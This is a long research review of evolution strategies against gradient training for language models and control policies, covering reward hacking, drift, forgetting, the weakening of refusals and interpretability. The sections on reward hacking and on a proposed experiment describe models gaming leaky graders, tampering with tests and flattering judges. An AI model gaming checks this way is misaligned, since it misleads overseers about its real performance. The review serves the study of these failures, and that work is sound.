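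### Later work on evolution strategies

No one appears to have published a later test of evolution strategies on coding or agent tasks with an exploitable grader, or against a learned reward model. Of the later studies, Hayes and colleagues and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* measured success over repeated attempts, while *Cooperative Coevolution* trained agents but aimed to reduce the cost.

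The nearest evidence comes from evolutionary search over text. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had language models write strategies for simulated institutions with loopholes in their rules. It compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with several methods that do not update the model's weights. One of these keeps a population of written strategies, has a language model combine and mutate two parents, and retains the strategies that score highest under the same reward function that GRPO uses. GRPO found loopholes more effectively than the other methods, with a 25-fold gap in an example about social media engagement.

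This result concerns what each method could change at least as much as whether it used gradients. The population search could only rewrite strategies, while GRPO could change the model that writes them. Evolution strategies also change the model, so the result should not be counted as a safety advantage for evolution.

### Hacking through weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three places where optimisation can act on a language model system: the weights, the selection among sampled answers, and a prompt that the system keeps and revises. Optimisation at any of the three can exploit a flawed score. The paper contains mathematics and a small numerical example but no new experiments on language models. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1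 to 80.0 per cent by copying vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Part of the analysis bears on the low KL divergence of the models that Qiu and colleagues evolved. Suppose the proxy's error on any answer lies within a range of width M. If a policy has moved a KL divergence of d from the original, its average overestimate can have grown by at most

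$$M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

With M = 1, the extra error is at most 0.37 for a divergence of 0.27 nats and at most 0.89 for 1.6 nats, provided the divergence is measured over whole answers. Staying close to the original model therefore guarantees a limit on the extra error, but the limit is loose.

A policy that stays closer to the original model can still exploit the proxy more, as one of Wahi's examples shows. The original model chooses among three worthless answers, each a third of the time, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a reward of 1. A policy that picks a different answer 70 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the original and picks the overrated answer only 15 per cent of the time. A second policy has a divergence of 0.013, about a twentieth as large, but picks the overrated answer 40 per cent of the time.

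Wahi's larger example has five answers and two flawed proxies. One proxy overrates answers that the original model rarely gives. Under flexible optimisation against this proxy, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under best-of-n selection, it eventually falls to 0.10. A restricted method, which can only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction by a limited amount, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the rare bad answer. With the other proxy, which overrates the answer the model already gives most often, the restricted method ends at 0.04, well below where it started.

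If evolution strategies hack less because they change a model's behaviour less, they should also fail to find hacks that are rare in the original model, but offer little protection against those it already tends towards, such as flattering the user. The conciseness hack was rare, since an instruction-tuned model hardly ever answers a question with a meaningless symbol.

Wahi declines to rank the three methods by safety, because a method's exposure to reward hacking depends on which errors it can reach and how well it searches. Evolution strategies and GRPO both change all the weights, so in principle they can reach the same policies. Any difference in reward hacking between them must therefore come from how they search.

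### An experiment that would decide

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) already provides most of the design. It trained four models of 7 to 14 billion weights with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems and held back another 163. The reward combined a format bonus with the score from a leaky grader, which a program can fool. A strict grader was used only to audit the results. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Qiu and colleagues had already trained with evolution strategies on Countdown. Adding evolution strategies to this set-up would be a modest extension.

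A lack of hacking under evolution strategies is informative only if GRPO hacks in the same environment, and it may not. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In supervised training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the underlying model affected hacking more than the search procedure did. The comparison therefore has to include several model families.

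The two methods should be compared using models with equal pass rates on the strict grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimisation, so a method that has learned less will look safer. Saving the models at many points in training would make it possible to pair them this way, and plotting pass rates on the two graders against each other would show where each method begins to improve only on the leaky grader. The analysis should include every run, whether or not it produced hacking. Reliably distinguishing a hacking rate of 50 per cent from one of 10 per cent takes about 20 runs per method, and the conciseness experiment had only four per setting.

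Varying σ and the decoding method would test the explanations. If smoothing prevents hacks, hacking at a given strict pass rate should fall as σ rises. If the cause is a single noise draw per answer, σ should matter little. If the cause is greedy decoding, hacking should return once the perturbed models sample their tokens. The usable range of σ is narrow, since quadrupling the usual value ruined training in the EGGROLL experiments, but changing it by even a factor of two or three would be informative. Further GRPO runs with the gradient penalty would show whether flat solutions found by backpropagation are as safe as those found by evolution strategies.

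Part of this could be done without new training. A participant in the forum discussion suggested measuring the reward around hacked solutions as the noise increases. Anyone with hacked and honest models of equal score could add noise of several sizes to both and see which lose more reward. If the hacked models lose no more than the honest ones, the fragile-hack argument fails for that kind of hack, whatever the result of the conciseness experiment.

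The strict grader will have gaps too. Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie benchmark, in which language model judges detected test tampering better than held-out tests did, so the audit should use both judges and held-out tests. Wahi recommends adding a few impossible problems with deliberately wrong official answers. A model that solves problems honestly should fail these, so one that passes has probably found a way to read the answers.

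## What undirected noise damages during and after training

A grader, however strict, examines only one task, but noise in every weight also changes what a policy does on other tasks. During training, some perturbed copies may do something dangerous before the program scores them. After training, changes that the reward never tested remain in the finished model and may have weakened older abilities or safeguards.

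### Perturbed policies on real equipment

A simulated robot can fall without damage, but on a real robot each noisy copy has to control the machine for a whole episode, and the only way to identify a bad copy is to run it. If one copy in 1,000 broke something, the fastest search that Mania and colleagues ran on a two-legged walker, which took 24,000 episodes, would include about 24 accidents. Adding noise to actions is risky too, but that noise partly cancels out from step to step, whereas a copy with bad weights repeats its mistake.

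Large networks make the problem worse because their weights differ greatly in sensitivity. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, point out that a change just after the input spreads through every later layer, while a change near the output does not. Noise that suits the insensitive weights therefore wrecks the network through the sensitive ones. Their remedy measures how much a mutation δ changes the network's outputs. The program records I sets of readings x while the parent network runs, then computes

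$$D(\delta) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\left(f_k(x_i; w) - f_k(x_i; w+\delta)\right)^2$$

where w stands for the parent's weights and f_k for its k-th output. This takes no further episodes, because the readings are already on file.

The simpler version of the method picks a random direction and adjusts the length of the mutation until D reaches a chosen value. It needs only forward passes, but a few very sensitive weights can account for all of D. The other version uses backpropagation to measure how strongly the outputs depend on each weight, then divides that weight's noise by the result. For example, suppose a unit change in one weight alters a torque by 5, and a unit change in another alters it by 0.05. Noise of 0.1 in each weight would change the torque by 0.5 and 0.005. After the division, the weights change by 0.02 and 2, and each alters the torque by 0.1. This version still needs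 no derivative of the reward, but the network must be differentiable.

Lehman and colleagues found that the gradient version let a simple genetic algorithm evolve networks with hundreds of thousands of connections, or more than a dozen layers, on tasks where ordinary mutation failed. The gradient version also did better than the rescaling version, especially on large recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Such and colleagues evolved Atari networks with 4 million weights using plain noise, and later work did the same with language models a thousand times larger.

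"Safe" here means only that the offspring behaves much like its parent, so if the parent drives into walls, the offspring will too. In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) adapted the idea to avoid harm. Their Safety-Oriented Search runs alongside PPO and stores the states in which the agent incurred a cost, for example by coming too close to a hazard. From time to time it makes perturbed copies of the policy, dividing each weight's noise by how sensitive the policy's actions are to that weight in the stored states. A floor on the sensitivity keeps insensitive weights from moving too far.

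The noise still has no preferred direction, so half of these copies may handle a hazard worse. The program keeps only the copies that earn at least as much reward as the current policy with no higher cost. Among these, it picks the one that least often breaks three hand-written rules, one of which is that a robot with a hazard close in front must turn or back away. If no copy qualifies, PPO continues.

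Marchesini and colleagues tested this on simulated robots from the Safety Gym benchmark, with ten runs per method. Rewards stayed close to those of plain PPO, while safety violations fell to about the same level as with a method that penalises them directly. Robots trained with the penalty method often learned to stand still or drive in circles. The search added about 4 per cent to training time.

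The search earned less reward than PPO and incurred more cost when it used plain Gaussian noise instead of the scaled noise. A rule that accepts only copies at least as good should have prevented this, so some bad copies probably passed by luck because the evaluations were short. The procedure also requires a simulator, where copies can fail harmlessly. It makes the policy that reaches the robot safer, but does not make it safe to evolve a policy on the robot itself.

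### Old abilities lost to a new task

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task destroys a network's earlier abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* tested for it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown puzzles and measuring the saved versions' accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy almost stopped rising after about 200 updates. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best, whereas under GRPO HellaSwag accuracy held steady.

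After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights unchanged to within a millionth, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them. The paper attributes the forgetting to these large, dense changes. Its evidence is an association in one model, with one training task and one test of older abilities.

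*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates of evolution strategies for each. After each task it measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and obedience to instructions with the 541 prompts of IFEval. The scores are in per cent:

| Last task trained | MMLU, evolution strategies | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, evolution strategies | IFEval, GRPO |
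|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

Evolution strategies lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while GRPO gained 0.8. Each MMLU score has a standard error of under 0.4 points, so the loss is much too large to be sampling error. It developed after the first task, when the two methods were still level. On IFEval, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but the benchmark has so few prompts that each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

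Performance on tasks learned earlier also fell. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy under evolution strategies dropped from 75.4 per cent after the second task to 64.9 per cent after the fourth, though results varied widely between runs. Under GRPO it stayed at about 70 per cent. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent under evolution strategies and rose slightly under GRPO. Evolution strategies also had a beneficial side effect, raising the Qwen model's chemistry score from about 64 to 69 per cent before it had trained on any chemistry.

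The paper also reports how far each stage of training moved the model's outputs on the other three tasks, as a share of the movement on the task being trained. The average over three runs was 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, so the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues found in their conciseness test does not hold for evolution strategies in general. The contrast with GRPO is not very firm, because the standard deviation across the three evolution strategies runs was 0.41. By the end of the Llama run, GRPO had also moved the outputs further than evolution strategies on one of the four tasks and about as far on another.

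### Signal and diffusion

The same paper explains the large weight changes as mostly a random walk. Consider one weight that has no effect on the reward. An update changes it by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where ε_ij is the noise that copy i received in weight j. The scores contain no information about this noise, so for given z-scores the sum is Gaussian with mean zero and variance (α²/N²)ΣZ_i². The squares of N z-scores always add up to N, which makes the variance α²/N. Every update draws fresh noise, so after T updates the variance is α²T/N. Adding this up over d weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting model:

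$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

The formula has nothing to fit. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4.02 billion, it predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

| Updates | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

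Learning happens along the few directions that affect the reward. In a direction with curvature λ, each update multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by about 1 − ασλ/σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the copies' scores. This moves the weights toward the optimum, as gradient ascent does, and also corrects random movement, so drift in that direction levels off. Where λ is zero, nothing corrects the drift and the weights diffuse indefinitely. Gradient ascent without noise would leave the weights unchanged in those directions.

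*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found both patterns when it tracked individual parts of the network over 500 updates. The large weight matrices, which hold nearly all the weights, drifted at within 10 per cent of the predicted rate. The small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers did not follow the predicted rate. In the Llama model, most of these had covered 90 per cent of their final squared distance by about update 130, as expected if the reward constrains them.

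This explains the most worrying feature of the HellaSwag result, that the damage continued after Countdown had stopped improving. Near the optimum the signal disappears, but the steps don't shrink, because z-scoring rescales the copies' scores to a standard deviation of 1 however little they differ. If the scores differ only by luck, these full-sized steps are pure diffusion.

With the usual setting α = σ/2, after T = 4N updates the central model has drifted as far from the original as a noisy copy is from the central model. With 30 copies, this takes only 120 updates.

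### Perpendicular changes that lead to the same plateau

The weight changes from evolution strategies and GRPO were nearly perpendicular, yet models mixed from the two in any proportion stayed accurate. Diffusion helps explain this. Suppose the reward depended only on latitude, and two hikers had to get 1 kilometre further north. One goes straight there, while the other also gets 1 kilometre north but drifts 87 kilometres east. Their routes are almost at right angles, but every point on the straight line between their destinations has the same latitude and therefore the same reward.

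The hiker comparison overstates how much the two methods' changes overlap. The cosine of the angle between the hikers' routes is about 1/87, or 0.011, but the measured cosine after Countdown was 0.0001. Multiplying that by the distance of 87 shows that evolution strategies moved the model only 0.009 in GRPO's direction, while GRPO moved it 1.00. Chance alone would typically move it 0.0014, so there is some real overlap, but evolution strategies did not simply make GRPO's useful change and add drift. Either many different changes solve Countdown, or most of GRPO's change was unnecessary too. The paper gets a cosine of the right size from its own theory by assuming about 100 relevant directions, but it has not measured that number.

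Another of its experiments suggests why GRPO does less damage. The researchers moved a model step by step along each method's direction and tested it on MMLU and IFEval. Scores fell about as fast along the evolution strategies direction as along a random one, and faster along GRPO's. GRPO therefore seems to preserve old abilities because it moves the model only a very short distance.

### Large drift without forgetting

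*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found similar drift but little forgetting. Evolution strategies moved the models' weights by 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the length of the original weight vector, 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. For the three models trained on school mathematics, average single-attempt accuracy on the five other tasks changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points under GRPO. With 32 attempts, evolution strategies did better than GRPO.

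The paper then reset every weight change of up to 0.0015 to zero. This undid 78 to 93 per cent of all the changes, and accuracy on the trained task stayed roughly the same. The result fits the diffusion account, in which most of the weight movement does not improve performance on the task.

It attributes the earlier HellaSwag result to overfitting on a small training set. Overfitting may explain that result, but the MMLU losses came from runs whose test accuracy showed no overfitting on any trained task, even with only 200 training questions per task. Drift can't be the whole explanation either, since these models drifted and kept their abilities. The harm from a given amount of drift probably depends on the model and the ability tested. Training the same model for the same number of updates, once on 200 questions and once on several thousand, would separate the two explanations, because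 the drift formula doesn't depend on training set size.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't measure this behaviour, so drift could weaken it without changing the score. No one appears to have published a comparison of a model's refusals before and after training with evolution strategies on an ordinary task.

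*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat in random directions and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The model stayed safe within a region around its original weights, called a safety basin, but its safeguards collapsed almost like a step function beyond it. Larger models had wider basins. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that one large step can carry a model out of such a basin, while many small ones might stay inside. The small steps of evolution strategies add up, though, and can still carry a model out. Because the edge is abrupt, a slow decline on a test like MMLU might give no warning before the safeguards fail.

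Whether a weight change harms safety depends on its direction as well as its distance. According to *AsFT* (2025), a model can move a long way along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions and remain safe, but quickly becomes unsafe along certain directions perpendicular to that line. Undirected drift moves a model very little in any one direction. After 100 updates the Qwen3 model had moved 87 in total, but only about 0.0014 along any single direction chosen in advance. GRPO moved it only 1.00, but that movement could still be in a harmful direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning carried the weights out of the basin, while random perturbations within it left safety intact. Evolution strategies might therefore harm refusals less than their distance suggests, unless the drift is long enough to leave the basin in a random direction.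 Nobody has measured where the basin's edge lies for the evolved models.

The closest study, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), used evolution strategies to repair safeguards in VibeThinker-3B, a small model that its developers had tuned for reasoning. The researchers trained it on 30 prompts, with 30 copies of the model per update. A judge model graded how much each answer and its visible reasoning helped with harmful requests, and how useful the answers to harmless requests were. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so that some copies would behave safely and the scores would differ. When tested without this prompt, the trained model gave fewer unsafe answers than the original and kept most of its mathematical ability.

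This shows that evolution strategies can strengthen refusals when the reward measures them, but it doesn't show what happens to refusals otherwise. The same judge model scored responses during both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge.

Latif and colleagues also give a reason to include gradient-trained models in any test. They compared published versions of OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 35.4 per cent of the time, and a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics did so 39.2 per cent of the time. A decline in refusals under evolution strategies would count against the method only if it exceeded the decline under GRPO at equal task accuracy. The models from the HellaSwag study are public, so a first check would need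 no new training.

### Limiting the drift

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the four-task experiment, 300 updates per task caused a marked loss of earlier skills, so *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* used 100, with some loss of accuracy on the newest task. Distance grows with the square root of the number of updates, so stopping at 100 instead of 300 reduces it by about 42 per cent.

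A larger population also reduces drift, because squared drift is proportional to 1/N while the average progress per update hardly depends on N. Using four times as many copies halves the drift distance but takes four times as many trials. Smaller steps work equally well. On a straight slope, progress is proportional to αT, so halving α and doubling T gives the same progress with half the squared drift, and takes the same number of trials as doubling N.

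Using too small a population can even reduce performance on the trained task. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the average reward of a model with 0.5 billion weights fell from 0.478 at update 100 to 0.442 at update 300 with 8 copies per update. With 32 copies, it rose from 0.510 to 0.525. The reward of a model with 3 billion weights barely fell with 8 copies, so drift seems to reduce larger models' performance on the trained task less.

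Ordinary weight decay, which Salimans and colleagues used on networks trained from scratch, shrinks all weights towards zero. In a pretrained model that would erode what the weights already encode. Anchored weight decay pulls them towards the original model instead:

$$u_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,u_t + \alpha\,\hat g_t$$

Here u is the displacement of the weights from the original model, ĝ is the usual average of noise weighted by z-scores, and λ is now the strength of the anchor. Latif and colleagues used this rule in their safety training and credit it to Schweighofer and colleagues, who introduced it to protect earlier abilities. Each update removes a fraction αλ of the displacement, so drift no longer grows without limit. If αλ is 0.01, drift levels off at the distance it would cover in about 50 updates without the anchor. For the Qwen3 model, that distance would be 62.

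However, the anchor restrains useful learning as well as drift. Under a constant push in a useful direction, the same setting stops the weights after the equivalent of 100 updates. It also restrains movement equally in every direction, although safeguards tolerate far more movement in some directions than in others. A designer who knows which safeguards matter can test them directly by mixing harmful requests into the training questions and scoring the refusals. This makes refusal part of the proxy reward, and it protects refusals only for the kinds of request that someone thought to include.

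## Whether evolved networks are easier to understand

Tests protect only the behaviour that someone thought to test. If people could read a policy's internals, they might notice a weakened safeguard or a reward hack that the tests missed. Gradient-free search might make this easier in three ways: it might allow policies simple enough to read, organise large networks better than gradient descent does, or make any network it trains easier to interpret. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others.

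### Policies simple enough to read

The linear policies of Mania and colleagues are about as easy to read as a policy can be. For the walker, the policy is a table with 4 rows, one per motor, and 20 columns, one per reading. If the entry for the left knee and the tilt of the body is 0.5, one more unit of tilt adds 0.5 to the knee's torque, whatever the other 19 readings are. In a network with internal units, the effect of tilt could depend on all the other readings. Augmented random search also rescales the readings, so converting the entries back into physical units requires the mean and spread of each reading.

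Linear policies can handle hard tasks. Mania and colleagues found linear policies for the simulated humanoid that averaged over 11,500 points, the highest reward reported at the time. But the humanoid has 376 readings and 17 motors, so its policy is a table of 6,392 weights. Each weight has a clear meaning, yet nobody could foresee from thousands of them how the robot will move, because every torque changes the readings that determine the next one. Watching a humanoid is a far quicker way to discover that it has learned to stand still than reading its table.

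The smallest networks that Oller and colleagues drew at random for CartPole are easier to check. A network with no internal units adds up weighted readings of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then pushes left or right depending on the total. A person can confirm by hand that it pushes the cart towards the side the pole is leaning. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2019) evolved very small networks for Atari games, but a separate component first turns the screen into a code, so anyone reading the six neurons also has to work out what the code stands for.

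In all these cases, the policy is readable because of its form, and the same table of weights would be just as readable if gradients had produced it. Mania and colleagues point out that Rajeswaran and colleagues had already used natural policy gradients to train linear policies for the same robots, with competitive results. Random search is still useful for linear policies because it trains them in relatively few simulator steps.

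Gradient-free search has a clearer advantage when the readable part of a policy has no derivative. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) evolved agents that play games using only a small fraction of the screen. Each agent ranks patches of the image and discards all but the top few. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the selection unchanged and occasionally swaps one patch for another, so backpropagation gets no useful derivative through this step. Evolution can still train the agent because it needs only the final score. The agents had at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods because a few parameters generate the much larger table of attention between patches.

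A person can highlight the chosen patches on the screen to see what the agent's decisions depend on. This would reveal, for example, that a driving agent relied on the score display instead of the road. The patches do not show how the agent uses the information in them, so two agents could select the same patches of a bend and steer in opposite directions. Gradients are harder to use here but not impossible, since a policy gradient method can make the patch selection random and treat it as one more action.

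Eliya and Herrmann (2020), in *Evolutionary Selective Imitation*, evolved a small set of examples for a network to imitate, rather than the network's weights. Each example pairs a situation with an action. Their program repeatedly replaces half of the examples with moments from the best run so far, trains a fresh network on the new set by backpropagation, and scores the result. A two-legged walker learned to walk from only 25 examples, few enough for a person to look through one by one. Eliya and Herrmann suggest that such examples might have exposed the boat-racing agent that went round in circles, since they would all have come from one part of the course, but they didn't test this. The examples also specify the walker's behaviour at only 25 moments. The rest depends on the network's 2,804 weights, which are no easier to interpret than usual.

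### The Picbreeder skull

The main evidence that a search without gradients can organise a network better than gradient training comes from networks that generate pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with gradient-trained networks that produce the same picture.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated them to produce the next generation. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from. They found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, often without aiming for them.

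A small network generates each image. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Running it for every point produces the whole image. Each internal neuron also has a value at every point, so researchers can show that neuron's complete behaviour as an image too. They can't do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original evolved wiring. They then replaced the layered network's weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 updates to reproduce the skull. The resulting skull looks identical to the evolved one.

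The neurons in the two networks produce very different images. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons show the outline of the skull, and others the eyes, nose or mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct neuron images, because the other neurons pass earlier results forward unchanged. The gradient-trained network contains a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only in the output.

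Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image, a procedure they call a weight sweep. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed the width of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top. Sweeps of the gradient-trained skull network produced only meaningless distortions. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed its stem.

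"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the gradient-trained pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately, although one computation could produce both. It is entangled because features that ought to be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, change together. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which computes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

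The contrast held up in several checks. Gradient descent might have found an orderly solution spread across combinations of neurons, so the researchers redrew the skull network using its principal components, the combinations that account for most of the variation. The images became slightly more orderly but remained much less orderly than the evolved ones. The contrast also appeared when the researchers swept weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the network is divided into neurons, and when they trained networks with ReLU units, a standard type, instead of Picbreeder's mixture of sines, Gaussians and other functions. They chose the sweeps shown in the paper to present both networks at their best, and published all the others. However, the study covers only three images, and the researchers judged each mostly by how the neurons look.

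### Why the evolved skull was orderly

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the networks acquired their features. The skull image's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and they also roughly resembled a face before then. A neuron that receives only symmetrical inputs gives a symmetrical output, so later additions inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished image, with no reward for finding symmetry first.

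This explanation does not depend on the absence of gradients. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed objective would usually fracture a network as well, and they cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley. The experiment used NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder, to reproduce finished Picbreeder images without people making the selections. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals that drew the same images. The extra size is only indirect evidence of fracture, but we would expect it if the networks had solved the same subproblem several times.

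Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in at least three ways that could matter:

- its users had no fixed goal and followed whatever looked interesting;
- NEAT starts with tiny networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations;
- people made the selections, and people tend to like symmetry.

Woolley and Stanley's networks also grew, so growth alone doesn't seem to be enough. Their experiment removed both the open-ended goals and the human choices, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The comparison with gradient descent is also uneven, because the target images had already been drawn by an evolved network and kept by people who liked them. Nobody has an equivalent collection of images that gradient descent found first.

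Evolution strategies are more like the gradient descent in this study than like Picbreeder. They adjust the weights of a fixed architecture to increase a fixed reward, and no person looks at the intermediate results. On this evidence, a policy trained with evolution strategies should be about as fractured as one trained with gradients.

### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Two follow-ups from 2026 found that gradient descent can produce more orderly versions of the same images. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) first kept the evolved wiring and trained the remaining weights from random values. With suitable settings, many neurons became symmetrical, but the result was fragile, and training never recovered the full order of the evolved network.

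Do and colleagues then pruned densely connected networks. Whenever two neurons in a layer produced nearly the same image, their program removed one, retrained the network and repeated the process. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving neurons were visibly more regular. To measure the effect, they changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 with the same number of weights left, while the new method scored above 0 on all three images. So it matters which connections remain as well as how many. A weakness of the score is that a weight that barely affects the image also counts as a success.

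Each image also had a best number of layers, and the score fell quickly when the network was shallower or deeper. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three images, the orderly structure disappeared. This is discouraging for larger models, which have to perform far more tasks.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same architecture but changes the training objective. Its co-authors include Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original skull study. A second network tries to compress each neuron's image into two numbers and rebuild it from them. Gradient descent then trains the main network both to draw the butterfly and to have neurons whose images are easy to compress. This favours symmetry because regular patterns compress well.

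The successful runs had clearly more regular neurons than ordinary training produced, but the butterfly's body was slightly blurred. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers judged the images by much the same regularity that training had rewarded. A second experiment, with a more objective measure, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of the possible problems in division modulo 97. The network needed a median of 98,000 steps to solve the other half with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the best version of the new method. Regular internal structure may therefore help a network generalise, at least on a task this small, and researchers can make gradient descent favour it.

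Do and colleagues argue that orderly solutions lie in flatter regions, because disturbing one component leaves the others working. This might favour evolution strategies, which are biased towards such regions. But flatness depends on the score. Changing a weight that controls the width of the skull's mouth leaves a recognisable skull but alters many pixels. If the score is the match with a target image, evolution strategies penalise that change as heavily as a meaningless distortion of the same size.

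None of these three studies used evolution strategies to train networks to produce the images. Such an experiment would be small, with only a few thousand weights to adjust, and would test the claim far more directly than the comparison with Picbreeder does.

### Evolved and gradient-trained Atari players

Agents trained on the same games allow a more direct comparison. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three runs each. Five of the algorithms used gradients, and the other two were evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm. All the agents had nearly the same network design, with three layers of filters that scan the screen.

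The filters in the first layer act directly on the image, so a person can often interpret their weights. In networks that classify photographs, these filters nearly always include edge detectors. The gradient-trained Atari players sometimes had similar but less crisp filters. The evolved players' filters were less regular.

The networks received the four most recent frames of the game. In the gradient-trained players, the weights were usually largest for the current frame, which suggests that those agents relied mainly on the present. The evolved players showed no discernible preference for any frame, so their weights did not indicate which frames they relied on. Such and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because present observations have more influence on the gradient of the reward. The random drift of evolution strategies and the harmless mutations that a genetic algorithm keeps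 in its successful networks might also contribute.

These differences don't necessarily show up in how the agents play. The researchers trained image classifiers to identify which algorithm had produced a given game state. In the submarine game Seaquest, the classifier most often confused evolution strategies, the genetic algorithm and A2C, a policy gradient method, because all three tended to settle on the same mediocre strategy. Networks that behaved similarly again had different internals, but this time the evolved ones were less orderly, the reverse of the Picbreeder result.

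Adding noise to the agents' weights, a test similar to a weight sweep, gave results consistent with this. They tentatively suggested that actor-critic methods, which combine a policy gradient with a value function, were the most robust. But Lehman and colleagues had found evolution strategies more robust than a policy gradient method on the simulated humanoid, so the result may depend on the task.

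The same software can display the activity of every neuron while an agent plays, whichever algorithm trained the agent. It helped researchers find a neuron that responds to submarines in one gradient-trained agent. Evolved networks were no easier to interpret than gradient-trained ones in the first layer, where the comparison was most direct. That comparison relied largely on looking at filters, and it did not measure how well a person could predict what an agent would do.

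Even a very short description of an evolved network may not explain how it works. The genetic algorithm's lists of random seeds specify its Atari networks exactly, but a reader can't learn from them how the networks play.

### Language models

A language model tuned with evolution strategies gets most of its internal organisation from pretraining, which uses backpropagation. If pretraining leaves that organisation fractured, weight changes of a few per cent in mostly random directions are unlikely to repair it.

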